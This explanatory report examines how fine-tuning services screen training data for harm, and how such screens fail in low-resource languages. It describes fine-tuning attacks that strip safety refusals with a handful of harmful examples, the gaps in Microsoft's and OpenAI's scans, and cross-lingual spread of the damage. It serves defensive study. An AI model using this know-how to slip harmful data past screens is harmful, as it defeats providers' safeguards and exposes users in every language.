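# Screening fine-tuning data for harm in low-resource languages

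## What a data screen does and what makes a language low-resource

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually pairs of a prompt and a desired response. Several AI companies sell it as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer can then use the result. A few harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training, so the company has good reason to inspect the file before training. This inspection, called a data screen, usually relies on a harm classifier, or guard model, which is a second model that labels text as safe or harmful.

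Developers have built and tested most harm classifiers in English and a few other major languages, but customers can upload text in any language. Harmful examples in a language the classifier handles badly could pass the screen and damage the model, perhaps in every language. A screen can protect only hosted models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and train it without a provider seeing the data.

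### How fine-tuning undoes refusals

Take a public library that wants a chatbot for its readers. One training example might pair the prompt "Can I renew a book that someone else has reserved?" with the response "No, once another reader has reserved it, you have to return it by the due date." The file might hold a few hundred of these. Training changes the model's parameters θ by an amount Δθ that makes the desired responses more probable. For prompts u and responses a, it minimises the sum over all examples of

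−log p(a | u; θ + Δθ)

That expression doesn't depend on what the responses are about, so the calculation is the same whether they give the library's rules or burglary instructions.

Refusals come from an earlier round of similar training. Before release, developers train the model on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests, and then reward it for answers that human raters prefer. A customer's fine-tuning continues from that point and can overwrite the earlier training.

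Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that training on as few as ten harmful examples can make an aligned model answer many harmful requests. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own service, and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then tested each model on 330 different harmful requests and used GPT-4 to grade the replies. After training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, the share of test requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the attacks and defences that researchers have since developed for every stage before, during and after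 the training run.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful test requests. When the researchers forced the model from before safety training to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its violation rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. If much of a model's safety depends on its opening words, that would explain why so little training can remove it. When the chat model was trained on a hundred harmful examples, its violation rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

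Later open-weight models have not proved much more robust. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six of them on a hundred harmful examples, and refusal rates fell from above 90% to near zero on all six.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe, though usually to a lesser degree than harmful data does. In the 2023 experiments, one pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's violation rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five harmless datasets. The violation rate rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. One model had refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples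 it began its answer with a plan for the robbery. After the same amount of training on school mathematics problems, it still refused.

The team also examined the models' internal states. At the last word of a request, these states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 models. The separation shrank at the last position before the answer begins, and it shrank most in the models that had become most compliant. That fits the idea that refusals depend on the opening words of the answer, although such a measurement shows what information a model carries without showing what it uses. Either way, Alpaca contains no harmful content for a screen to find, so only a post-training check, which tests the fine-tuned model's behaviour before deployment, would detect this kind of loss.

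### From a label to a decision

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a fairly typical recent harm classifier. Its input is a prompt, alone or with its response, along with a written safety policy, a list of harm categories such as violence or self-harm, and instructions for the output format. It returns a category and one of three labels (safe, controversial or unsafe). For a response, it also indicates whether the response refuses the request.

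A harmful request paired with a refusal is a good training example. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a violation rate of 91.8% after fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, but 23.0% when they mixed in a hundred safety examples of this kind. A screen that read only the prompts would discard these useful pairs along with the harmful ones.

Other classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, and the owner chooses a cut-off. The same 2023 study ran two of these, Perspective and Detoxify, on its hundred harmful examples with a cut-off of 0.7. Perspective flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers, while Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% and 21%. GPT-4, with a written policy and a grading scale in its prompt, flagged all hundred examples. A screen can therefore miss most harmful examples even in English, and how many it misses depends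 heavily on the classifier.

A screen's score also depends on its cut-off for harm. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as harmful, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On the English test set ToxicChat, the largest version scores an F1 (a combined accuracy score, explained below) of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another English test set, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The better mode changes because the people who labelled the two test sets drew the line between safe and harmful in different places.

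A screen drops any single example that scores past the cut-off or sends it to a human reviewer. Screening a whole file requires a second rule, such as rejecting the file if any example is flagged, or if the flagged share exceeds some limit. Suppose a classifier catches only 5% of harmful text in some language. A file with 100 harmful examples would still trip the any-flag rule 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) if the misses were independent of one another. They probably aren't, because a classifier that cannot process a language will tend to miss all the harmful examples in it together.

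The any-flag rule also tends to reject large files from honest customers. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe text, a clean file of 1,000 examples will produce about ten flags. The screen's owner therefore has to accept files with some flags, so a file with a few harmful examples could also pass.

### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. There is no agreed threshold. *The Zeno's Paradox of ‘Low-Resource’ Languages* (2024) reviews the definitions in use and finds that they rely on different criteria, from a community's finances and history to its supply of dictionaries, data and trained people.

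*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes, and its classification is widely used. It is based on the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues, with Wikipedia articles as a measure of unlabelled text.

| Class | Digital resources | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no text or labelled data | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
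| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Plenty of text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | A great deal of text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Abundant text and labelled data | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

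Class 3 languages are hard to screen. They have plenty of raw text, so a language model can learn them, but a harm classifier also needs text labelled as harmful or safe. A model may therefore be fluent in a language even though the classifier screening its data has had very few labelled examples of harm to learn from.

The classes date from 2020, and languages move between them. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues for "low-resourced" over "low-resource" because the word should describe a state that a language can leave, as Arabic has. Indonesian, in class 3 above, makes up 5.4% of Qwen3Guard's training data, more than French or German. But all the languages outside the thirteen best-represented together make up 5.6% of that data, although the classifier's developers list 119 supported languages and dialects.

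The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text exists in it. Joshi and colleagues report that Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million, yet Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali 5,500. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a safety dataset for ten African languages, compares speaker numbers with the amount of text in a large web collection. Oromo has 37 million speakers and 88 megabytes of text, while Shona has 11 million speakers and 266 megabytes, about ten times as much per speaker.

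The pattern holds worldwide. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the language models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and found that speaker numbers explain only about 30% of the variation in how many models each language has. Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and ten models. Breton, with 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. These counts measure effort but not the quality of the models.

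Whether a language uses a familiar alphabet also does not reliably show whether it is low-resource or well covered. Amharic and Oromo are both major languages of Ethiopia. Amharic has its own script and nearly six times as much web text as Oromo, which uses Latin letters.

Even in a well-resourced language, people can write in ways a classifier has not learned. Hindi belongs to one of the top two classes, but many people type it in Latin letters, and this romanised text may look little like the Hindi in a training set. Others switch between languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Some mixtures are stable enough to have names, such as Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, covers Surzhyk alongside English and Ukrainian. A screen's owner who checks only which languages it covers will overlook these variations.

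### Counting the errors

A harm classifier can make two kinds of error, missed harm (harmful text labelled safe) and over-flagging (safe text labelled harmful). A confusion table counts both. The one below uses figures from *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), for GPT-3.5 Turbo labelling 4,500 comments without being given any examples.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe |
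|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments (2,300) | 1,489 | 811 (missed harm) |
| Safe comments (2,200) | 332 (over-flagging) | 1,868 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches: 1,489 of 2,300, or 0.647. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 1,489 of 1,821, or 0.818. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags, 332 of 2,200, or 0.151. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number:

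F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.723

GPT-4.1 did the same task with a precision of 0.940 and a recall of 0.582, which gives an F1 of about 0.72, the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. It wrongly flagged about 85 safe comments, roughly a quarter as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but missed about 150 more harmful ones.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, so classifiers with the same score can make very different errors. A classifier that misses half of all harmful text but never raises a false alarm has an F1 of 0.67, as does one that catches all harmful text but is wrong about half of what it flags. Given a file of 100 harmful examples, the first would let through 50 and the second none, but the second's false alarms on other files would infuriate customers.

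Azime and colleagues found that, on African languages, the Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the other guard models they tested tended to over-flag. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of eleven guard models, reports recall and the false-positive rate alongside F1, and highlights a low false-positive rate only where recall is at least 0.5. This recall threshold is sensible because a classifier that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of zero.

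Raw error counts can also mislead. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model for 17 languages that made 1,482 false alarms and missed 360 harmful responses. The false alarms outnumber the misses because only 16.6% of the test responses were harmful. The model flagged about 6% of the safe responses and missed about 7.5% of the harmful ones. The overall miss rate also obscures large differences between languages: the model missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi and 4.6% in English.

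Harmful examples are probably much rarer in customers' files than in any of these test sets, which lowers precision. Suppose GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same error rates as on the Balkan test set when screening a file of 10,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. It would catch about 65 of the harmful examples and wrongly flag about 1,500 safe ones, so its precision would drop from 82% to 4%. Recall would stay at about 65%, and about 35 harmful examples would still be used in training.

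The owner of a screen then needs to know what gets through, in each language and each way of writing it that customers use, and what it does to the model. Ten examples broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals when they were the whole file. Whether 35 among thousands would do the same depends on the model and the rest of the data. Any damage may also spread beyond the language of the examples.

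## What existing services check, and in which languages

Microsoft and OpenAI have both checked customers' fine-tuning jobs by scanning the data before training and testing the model afterwards. Both companies list the kinds of harm they look for, but their public guides don't give the share of harmful examples that the scan catches in any language, including English. Microsoft names eight languages in which it trained and tested its harm classifier. OpenAI has reported improvements across 40 languages, but only relative to an older classifier, so the results don't show how much harm the newer one misses.

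OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 15 December 2026. Its checks are still a useful example because researchers and developers have tested them with both harmful and apparently harmless files and reported the results.

### Two checks at Microsoft

Suppose the library from the earlier example fine-tunes GPT-4o on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide from the GPT-4o period, describes an automatic scan that checks the library's file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm during import. If the scan finds content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts, and the library receives a message listing the types of harm, with a request to fix the data and try again.

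If the file passes, Microsoft trains the model on it. Before the library can deploy the new model, Microsoft simulates a conversation with it and checks its replies for the same four kinds of harm. If the rate of harmful replies is above an acceptable level, Microsoft withholds the model and again names the types of harm. The library pays nothing for a job that fails either check.

Microsoft keeps only the final verdict (deployable or not deployable) from these evaluations. This protects the customer's data, but no one can later tell from the verdict alone what the scan missed in a particular language.

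The guide doesn't give the severity at which a file fails. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, the company's harm classifier, explains the scale that the classifier uses, which has four levels:

| Level | Typical content |
|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | News, scientific or medical discussion of a harmful subject |
| 2 (low) | Prejudiced opinions, offensive language, mild depictions in fiction |
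| 4 (medium) | Insults aimed at identity groups, depictions of people seeking or following harmful instructions |
| 6 (high) | Explicit and severe harmful instructions, praise for severe harm |

If the scan of training data uses this scale, a harmful answer that the classifier places at 4 would stop the job under a threshold of 4 but go into training under a threshold of 6.

Customers can't adjust the thresholds, even when Microsoft has allowed them to relax the filters on their deployed models. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a job that failed for this reason after the scan reported violence in the validation file, with a count of 70. Ayala's organisation was training a classifier and needed those examples. A validation file holds examples that the customer sets aside to measure progress, so the scan evidently covers data that the model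 never learns from.

The scan may well have correctly flagged the text as violent. But training on a violent message labelled "violent" teaches a model to recognise violence, much as training on a harmful request paired with a refusal teaches it to refuse. A scan that checks only the text, and not what a model would learn from the pair, will block both kinds of example and hinder people building harm classifiers for languages that lack them.

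Microsoft's four categories (violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm) also leave out some harms. Step-by-step instructions for tax fraud fit none of them, but training a model to give such instructions teaches it to answer requests it should refuse. The test of the trained model covers the same four categories, so it has the same gap.

That test uses Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics. In the general process described in Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, a fine-tuned GPT-4o model writes adversarial prompts for the system under test, and a second GPT-4o model labels the risk in each reply, from very low to high. According to Microsoft's *Risk and safety evaluators*, the service then computes a defect rate, the percentage of replies that contain undesired content. If the test for fine-tuned models works the same way, the "acceptable rate" is the maximum defect rate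 allowed.

### Two checks at OpenAI

OpenAI first let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. According to its announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, OpenAI screened their training data with its Moderation API (a harm classifier it also offers to developers for free) and a "GPT-4 powered moderation system".

These two systems did not stop Qi and colleagues from training GPT-3.5 Turbo on files made up entirely of harmful examples later that year. GPT-4 flagged all of those examples when given a written policy, so a screen based on it could have caught the files. OpenAI's screen may have used a looser policy, a higher threshold for flagging an example, or a rule that allowed more flagged examples in a file. Knowing that a screen uses a capable model is therefore little help in predicting how much it will catch.

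OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, current in June 2026, covers only the second check. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice, propaganda, sexual content involving minors and instructions for self-harm. Each category has its own pass threshold. If the model misses any threshold, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. The "illicit" category would cover the tax fraud instructions missing from Microsoft's list.

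The public moderation model also has 13 categories, nine of which appear in the test of fine-tuned models. The test adds advice that violates OpenAI's policies, propaganda and two grades of sensitive data, but omits four of the public model's categories, including graphic violence. OpenAI therefore probably doesn't use only the public classifier to grade fine-tuned models.

The 2026 guide doesn't mention a data scan, but developers' error messages show that OpenAI kept scanning files well after 2023. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes a message that attributes the rejection to "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or an attempt to create outputs that violate them. The phrase "too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerated some flagged examples, but it's unclear whether the limit was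 a number or a share of the file. The difference matters most for small files. OpenAI accepted files with as few as ten examples, and ten were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A limit on the share of flagged examples could stop such a file where a limit on their number might not.

One developer ran every example through the public Moderation API before submitting them for fine-tuning, and it flagged very few. A second developer, in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, removed every example that the API flagged, but OpenAI still rejected the file. A third, in *Fine-tuning blocked*, complained that OpenAI had not clearly explained what triggers a rejection.

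These posts are weak evidence because the developers didn't publish their files, so nobody can tell whether the stricter screen caught real harm or flagged harmless text. But they fit OpenAI's 2023 account, in which a second system examines what the Moderation API lets through. They also mean that testing the public API, in any language, can't substitute for testing OpenAI's screen.

OpenAI's checks could also change without notice. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same dataset and settings that had previously produced an acceptable model, but the new model failed the safety test. A reply attributed the failure to a problem that OpenAI had since fixed. Anyone testing a provider's screening from outside would have to repeat the tests regularly.

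### Microsoft's eight languages

Microsoft's product page for Content Safety says that the classifier was specifically trained and tested in English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. This list omits Hindi, Arabic, Indonesian, Swahili and every language in the lower classes of Joshi and colleagues' table. The service accepts other languages, but Microsoft warns that the quality might vary and tells customers to do their own testing. The *Transparency Note* says that Content Safety might not be able to detect harmful content in languages that it "has not been trained or tested to process".

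At launch, Microsoft said it had trained the text model on more than 100 languages but designed it to support the same eight. The most likely explanation is that the training data included ordinary text in all those languages but labelled examples of harm mainly in the eight. If so, Content Safety can process Swahili text with some accuracy but has had little or no training in classifying it as harmful or harmless. It should still perform better than a classifier with no training in the language, though Microsoft's description doesn't show how much better.

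Microsoft also said that the classifier can handle text that mixes languages (code-switching) without being told which languages it contains. The example in the launch post, however, switches from English to French, and both are on the list of eight. Content Safety's custom categories, which let customers define their own harms, currently work well only in English, so customers can't easily use them to fill a gap in another language.

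Microsoft's fine-tuning guide doesn't list the languages covered by the scan on training files or name its classifier, so whether the scan is also limited to these eight languages can only be inferred. It would be surprising if the scan used a different classifier from Content Safety. Microsoft says that its checks on fine-tuning are "grounded in" Azure OpenAI's content filtering, and that Content Safety powers this filtering. The scan also looks for the same four kinds of harm as Content Safety, and both use severity levels.

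### OpenAI's 40 languages

OpenAI replaced its moderation model in September 2024 with one based on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) compares the two models on an internal test in 40 languages. The new model did 42% better overall and improved in all but one language. In low-resource languages such as Khmer and Swati, it did 70% better. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

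These relative gains can't be converted into recall. The first problem is that they don't show the starting score. OpenAI scored both models from 0 to 1, so a gain of 70% could take a classifier from 0.50 to 0.85, or from 0.10 to 0.17, which would leave it nearly as poor as before. In one earlier case, extra training data raised an OpenAI moderation model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, a relative gain of 32% that still left it far from reliable.

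Because no score can exceed 1, the ratios limit how well the old model can have scored. A 6.4-fold gain in Telugu means it scored at most 1/6.4, or about 0.16, and the same calculation gives at most 0.18 in Bengali and 0.22 in Marathi. OpenAI said in 2023 that the Moderation API was one of the two systems that screened training files, so for at least a year one of the two was very weak in three languages with tens of millions of speakers each.

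The new model's scores in these languages could lie anywhere below 1. OpenAI lists ten languages in which the new model beats the old model's English score: English itself, Spanish, German, Italian, Polish, Vietnamese, Portuguese, French, Chinese and Indonesian. The list does not include Telugu, Bengali, Marathi, Khmer or Swati. So Telugu, which gained the most in the test, apparently still scores below the old model's English score.

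A second difficulty is the measure OpenAI used, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). To compute it, one plots precision against recall at each cut-off, from the strictest to the loosest, and measures the area under the curve. A classifier that scores every harmful text above every safe text gets an AUPRC of 1, while one that scores at random gets roughly the share of harmful texts in the test set.

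AUPRC measures how well a classifier ranks harmful texts above safe ones, but a screen has to apply a single cut-off. Suppose a classifier gives every harmful text in Khmer a score of 0.3 and every safe one a score of 0.1. Its AUPRC in Khmer is a perfect 1, but a screen with a cut-off of 0.5 would catch none of the harmful texts. OpenAI says it calibrated the new model's scores to match the probability that a text breaks its policies. That would prevent this failure if the calibration holds in each language, but a single average over all languages can't confirm that it does.

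OpenAI has since published absolute scores by type of harm, but not by language. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an AUPRC of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but only 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The last two are closest to what harmful fine-tuning files tend to contain, which is requests for help with something dangerous and answers that provide it. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because AUPRC also depends on how common each type of harm is in the test set. Still, they suggest that the classifier is better at recognising explicit material than harmful instructions, even before accounting for differences between languages.

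The 2024 model was still current in mid-2026. The developer document just mentioned, dated 2 June 2026, calls it OpenAI's Moderation API model and gives test results from the original release. A month earlier, OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page described it as the company's most capable moderation model and showed that the label "latest" still pointed to the version of 26 September 2024. OpenAI shut down the older text-only models in October 2025, but in August 2026 its *Deprecations* page listed no planned shutdown for the 2024 model. The 2024 model presumably also took over the Moderation API's part in screening training files, but OpenAI's fine-tuning guide doesn't confirm that.

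Neither company's fine-tuning guide lists the languages used to test the trained model. The choice of test languages could matter more than the coverage of the data scan. If a file of harmful examples in Amharic passes the scan, a test in English will reveal the damage when the trained model complies with harmful requests in every language, but will miss it when the model does so only in Amharic.

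### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. It had planned to accept the last new jobs on 6 January 2027 but has since moved to an earlier date, as Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reported on 4 December.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job can no longer start one |
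| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can no longer start jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano shut down |
| 15 December 2026 | The remaining customers can no longer start jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini model of each shut down |

Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. For the four base models in the last row, that is only a month after the final fine-tuning jobs. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that customers who fine-tuned them will have no other OpenAI model on which to repeat the training.

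Because of the closure, outside researchers will have no self-serve way after 15 December to test whether OpenAI's data scan catches harmful examples in Bengali or Khmer. Nobody can repeat Qi and colleagues' experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo either.

Microsoft kept its own service open longer for some of the same models. It expected to be the only company offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April 2026, and it gave new customers until 31 March to sign up. It promised to continue training on GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and to run the resulting models until 31 March 2027.

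### Training without a screen

Other companies rent out computing power and software for fine-tuning open-weight models, and some leave far more of the process to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which customers supply the data and write the training code, including the rule that scores the model's answers, while the company runs the machines. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar service for open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and customers own the models they produce.

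A screen built to inspect an uploaded file works poorly when the customer's own code runs the training, because the examples are likely to reach the provider in small batches and there may never be a complete file to inspect beforehand. The provider would have to screen each batch as it arrived and keep a running count of flags to apply a rule such as "no more than 2% of the file". Customers can also train a model by rewarding some of its answers over others. Their data may then consist only of prompts, with no harmful answers for a classifier to find, and the harm would lie in which answers they reward.

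Even a perfect screen at a company that fine-tunes open-weight models would have a limited effect, because a customer whose file fails can train the same model on other hardware. A screen on a closed model is harder to avoid, because the provider keeps the parameters and the customer can't train the model elsewhere.

For open-weight models, a screen mainly protects people who want to keep harmful examples out of their training data. An organisation that collects its data from users, or buys it, may have harmful examples without knowing, and it can run a harm classifier over the data before training. It has some advantages over a customer of a hosted service. It can choose the classifier and the cut-off, keep harmful requests that are paired with refusals, and find out which languages its data contains and test the classifier on those before relying on it.

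## Judging how far harm learned in one language spreads

A screen that misses harmful Bengali examples is a much bigger problem if those examples also change how the model behaves in English, because every user of the model then faces the risk. If the damage stayed in Bengali, a provider could test the finished model in Bengali and withdraw it there.

The best evidence that harm learned in one language spreads to others comes from two open-weight models released in 2024. Training either one on a hundred harmful examples in one language made it more willing to answer harmful requests in other languages too. Experiments with backdoors, a narrower kind of harmful training, gave mixed results. In one, a behaviour that three models had learned in Hindi rarely appeared in English. No published experiment seems to have put harmful examples in a low-resource language through a real screen and then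 trained a model on those that passed, so the claim that such examples could pass and damage a model is an inference from separate findings.

### A hundred harmful examples in one language

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers. They took the pairs from BeaverTails, an English dataset, and machine-translated them into Italian, French, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Russian, Arabic and Tagalog. Each training run used one language and one pass over the data.

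They then tested the models in all nine languages, using 315 harmful prompts from one dataset and about 1,000 from another. Two automatic judges, Llama Guard 3 and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, assessed every reply. A reply counted as harmful only if both judges labelled it harmful, which reduces false alarms. These are the violation rates before and after training on the English examples:

| Test language | Qwen-2 before | Qwen-2 after | Llama-3.1 before | Llama-3.1 after |
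|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 1.3% | 60.0% |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 1.0% | 58.4% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 59.7% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 0.3% | 55.2% |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 9.5% | 57.4% |

In Llama-3.1, the damage spread almost evenly across languages. In Qwen-2, it was somewhat weaker in Bengali and Arabic, but the violation rate in Bengali still rose by 31 percentage points, even though the training data contained no Bengali.

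Spread in the opposite direction, from a poorly covered language into English, matters more for a screen. Poppi and colleagues also trained on Bengali, Hindi and Tagalog, and report that violation rates rose across the test languages whichever language they trained in. They plot these results as heat maps and call the increases substantial, but give no separate figures in the text for Bengali, Hindi or Tagalog into English. They do report that Qwen-2, after training on Chinese examples, gave harmful answers more often in English than in Chinese.

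The two judges may have made the damage in Bengali look smaller than it was. Suppose one judge flagged 90% of harmful Bengali answers and the other 87%, with independent errors. Only 78% would be flagged by both, and a true violation rate of 51% would appear as 40%. That would account for the whole gap between English and Bengali in Qwen-2. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' sensitivity may differ between languages. The problem is less serious for damage that spreads into English, because the judges are then reading English.

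Qwen-2 also became less capable in Bengali after the English training. Its Bengali score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 50.5 to 42.0, while its English score rose from 67.3 to 69.5. A model that writes worse Bengali may give fewer answers that a judge would recognise as harmful, even if it no longer refuses.

The experiment is good evidence that harm can spread between languages a model knows reasonably well. But the nine languages include none from sub-Saharan Africa, where many low-resource languages have tens of millions of speakers. The training files contained only harmful examples, whereas the harmful examples a screen misses may be a small part of a large file.

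### Parameters that languages share

Poppi and colleagues suspected that harm spreads because a model relies on many of the same parameters to refuse requests in every language. To find these parameters, they gave each one an importance score:

importance of parameter i = average over x of |(θᵢ after − θᵢ before) × ∂L(x)/∂θᵢ|

Here x is a harmful request with a harmful answer, and L(x) is −log p(answer | request), the quantity that fine-tuning minimises. The difference in brackets is how far training moved the parameter. The derivative, computed on the original model, is how strongly L changes with a small change in that parameter. Their product estimates how much the parameter's movement affected the probability of the harmful answer. A parameter that moved by 0.001 where the derivative is 2 scores 0.002, twice the score of one that moved by 0.01 where the derivative is 0.1.

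The scoring examples don't have to be in the training language. The researchers could take a model trained on harmful English data and score its parameters on harmful Bengali examples to find which changes mattered for Bengali. They kept the top-scoring 20% of parameters for each language. As a check, they copied one such set from the fine-tuned model into the original and changed nothing else. This raised the violation rate in English to about that of the fully fine-tuned model.

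They then measured how far the sets for two languages, A and B, overlap:

overlap = (number of parameters in both A and B) / (number of parameters in A)

Both sets contain 20% of the parameters, so two random sets would overlap by 20%. For a stricter baseline, the researchers also scored the parameters on ordinary instructions with harmless answers, in the same language as the training data. If the set for harmful text in another language overlaps more than the set for this harmless text, the overlap is related at least partly to harm.

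| Model and training language | Overlap with another language | Overlap with harmless text | Shared by all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, English | 61.5% (Arabic) to 90.5% (Italian) | 36.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen-2, Italian | 54.3% (Arabic) to 83.4% (English) | 36.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen-2, Chinese | 50.4% (Arabic, Bengali) to 84.6% (Italian) | 36.9% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1, English | 98.9% (all four) | 49.5% | 97.9% |
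| Llama-3.1, French | 67.2% (Hindi) to 69.3% (Tagalog) | 52.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1, Hindi | 66.7% (Russian) to 71.2% (Tagalog) | 50.8% | 57.0% |

Parameter overlap is always higher for harmful text in another language than for harmless text, but the margin varies widely. For Llama-3.1 trained in English, all five languages share almost all of the parameters. For Qwen-2 trained in Chinese, they share 40.7%, less than four percentage points above the baseline. This comparison slightly understates the overlap across languages, because a parameter must appear in all five sets to count as shared but in only two to count in the baseline.

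The method also raises the overlaps for reasons unrelated to refusals. Every score for a given model includes how far training moved the parameter, so a parameter that moved a lot will tend to appear in every language's set. This is probably why even harmless text overlaps by 36% to 53% rather than 20%. The harmful examples in different languages are also translations from a single dataset, so some of the overlap may reflect shared subject matter.

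The copying experiments are more convincing because they test what the model does. In Qwen-2 trained in English, the parameters that all five languages share make up about 9% of the weights (45.8% of 20%). Copying only these into the original model raised its violation rate to 31.7% in English and 29.8% in Bengali. These increases were between 60% and 70% of those from full fine-tuning. The researchers also copied shared parameters into a version of Llama-3.1 that other developers had adapted to Turkish, a language not used to find those parameters. Its violation rate rose from 2.9% to 19.4% in Turkish and from 0.9% to 25.7% in English.

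A provider may not be able to protect refusals by freezing these parameters during fine-tuning. Poppi and colleagues froze the shared set, repeated the harmful training and identified a new shared set. Copying the new set into the original Qwen-2 produced violation rates of 30.5% in English and 30.8% in Bengali, almost the same as before. The two sets had no parameters in common, but the formula guarantees this because a frozen parameter doesn't change and so scores zero. The researchers conclude that when the usual parameters are frozen, harmful training undermines refusals through others.

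A provider therefore can't compensate for a gap in its screening by locking a known set of parameters. The result also complicates the explanation of why the harm spread. If changing a completely different set of parameters can do the same damage, the shared set may be the parameters this training happened to change rather than the ones that store refusal behavior. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, cites the experiment as a sign that safety information is largely independent of language at the level of parameters, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that harm spread.

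### Languages that models know less well

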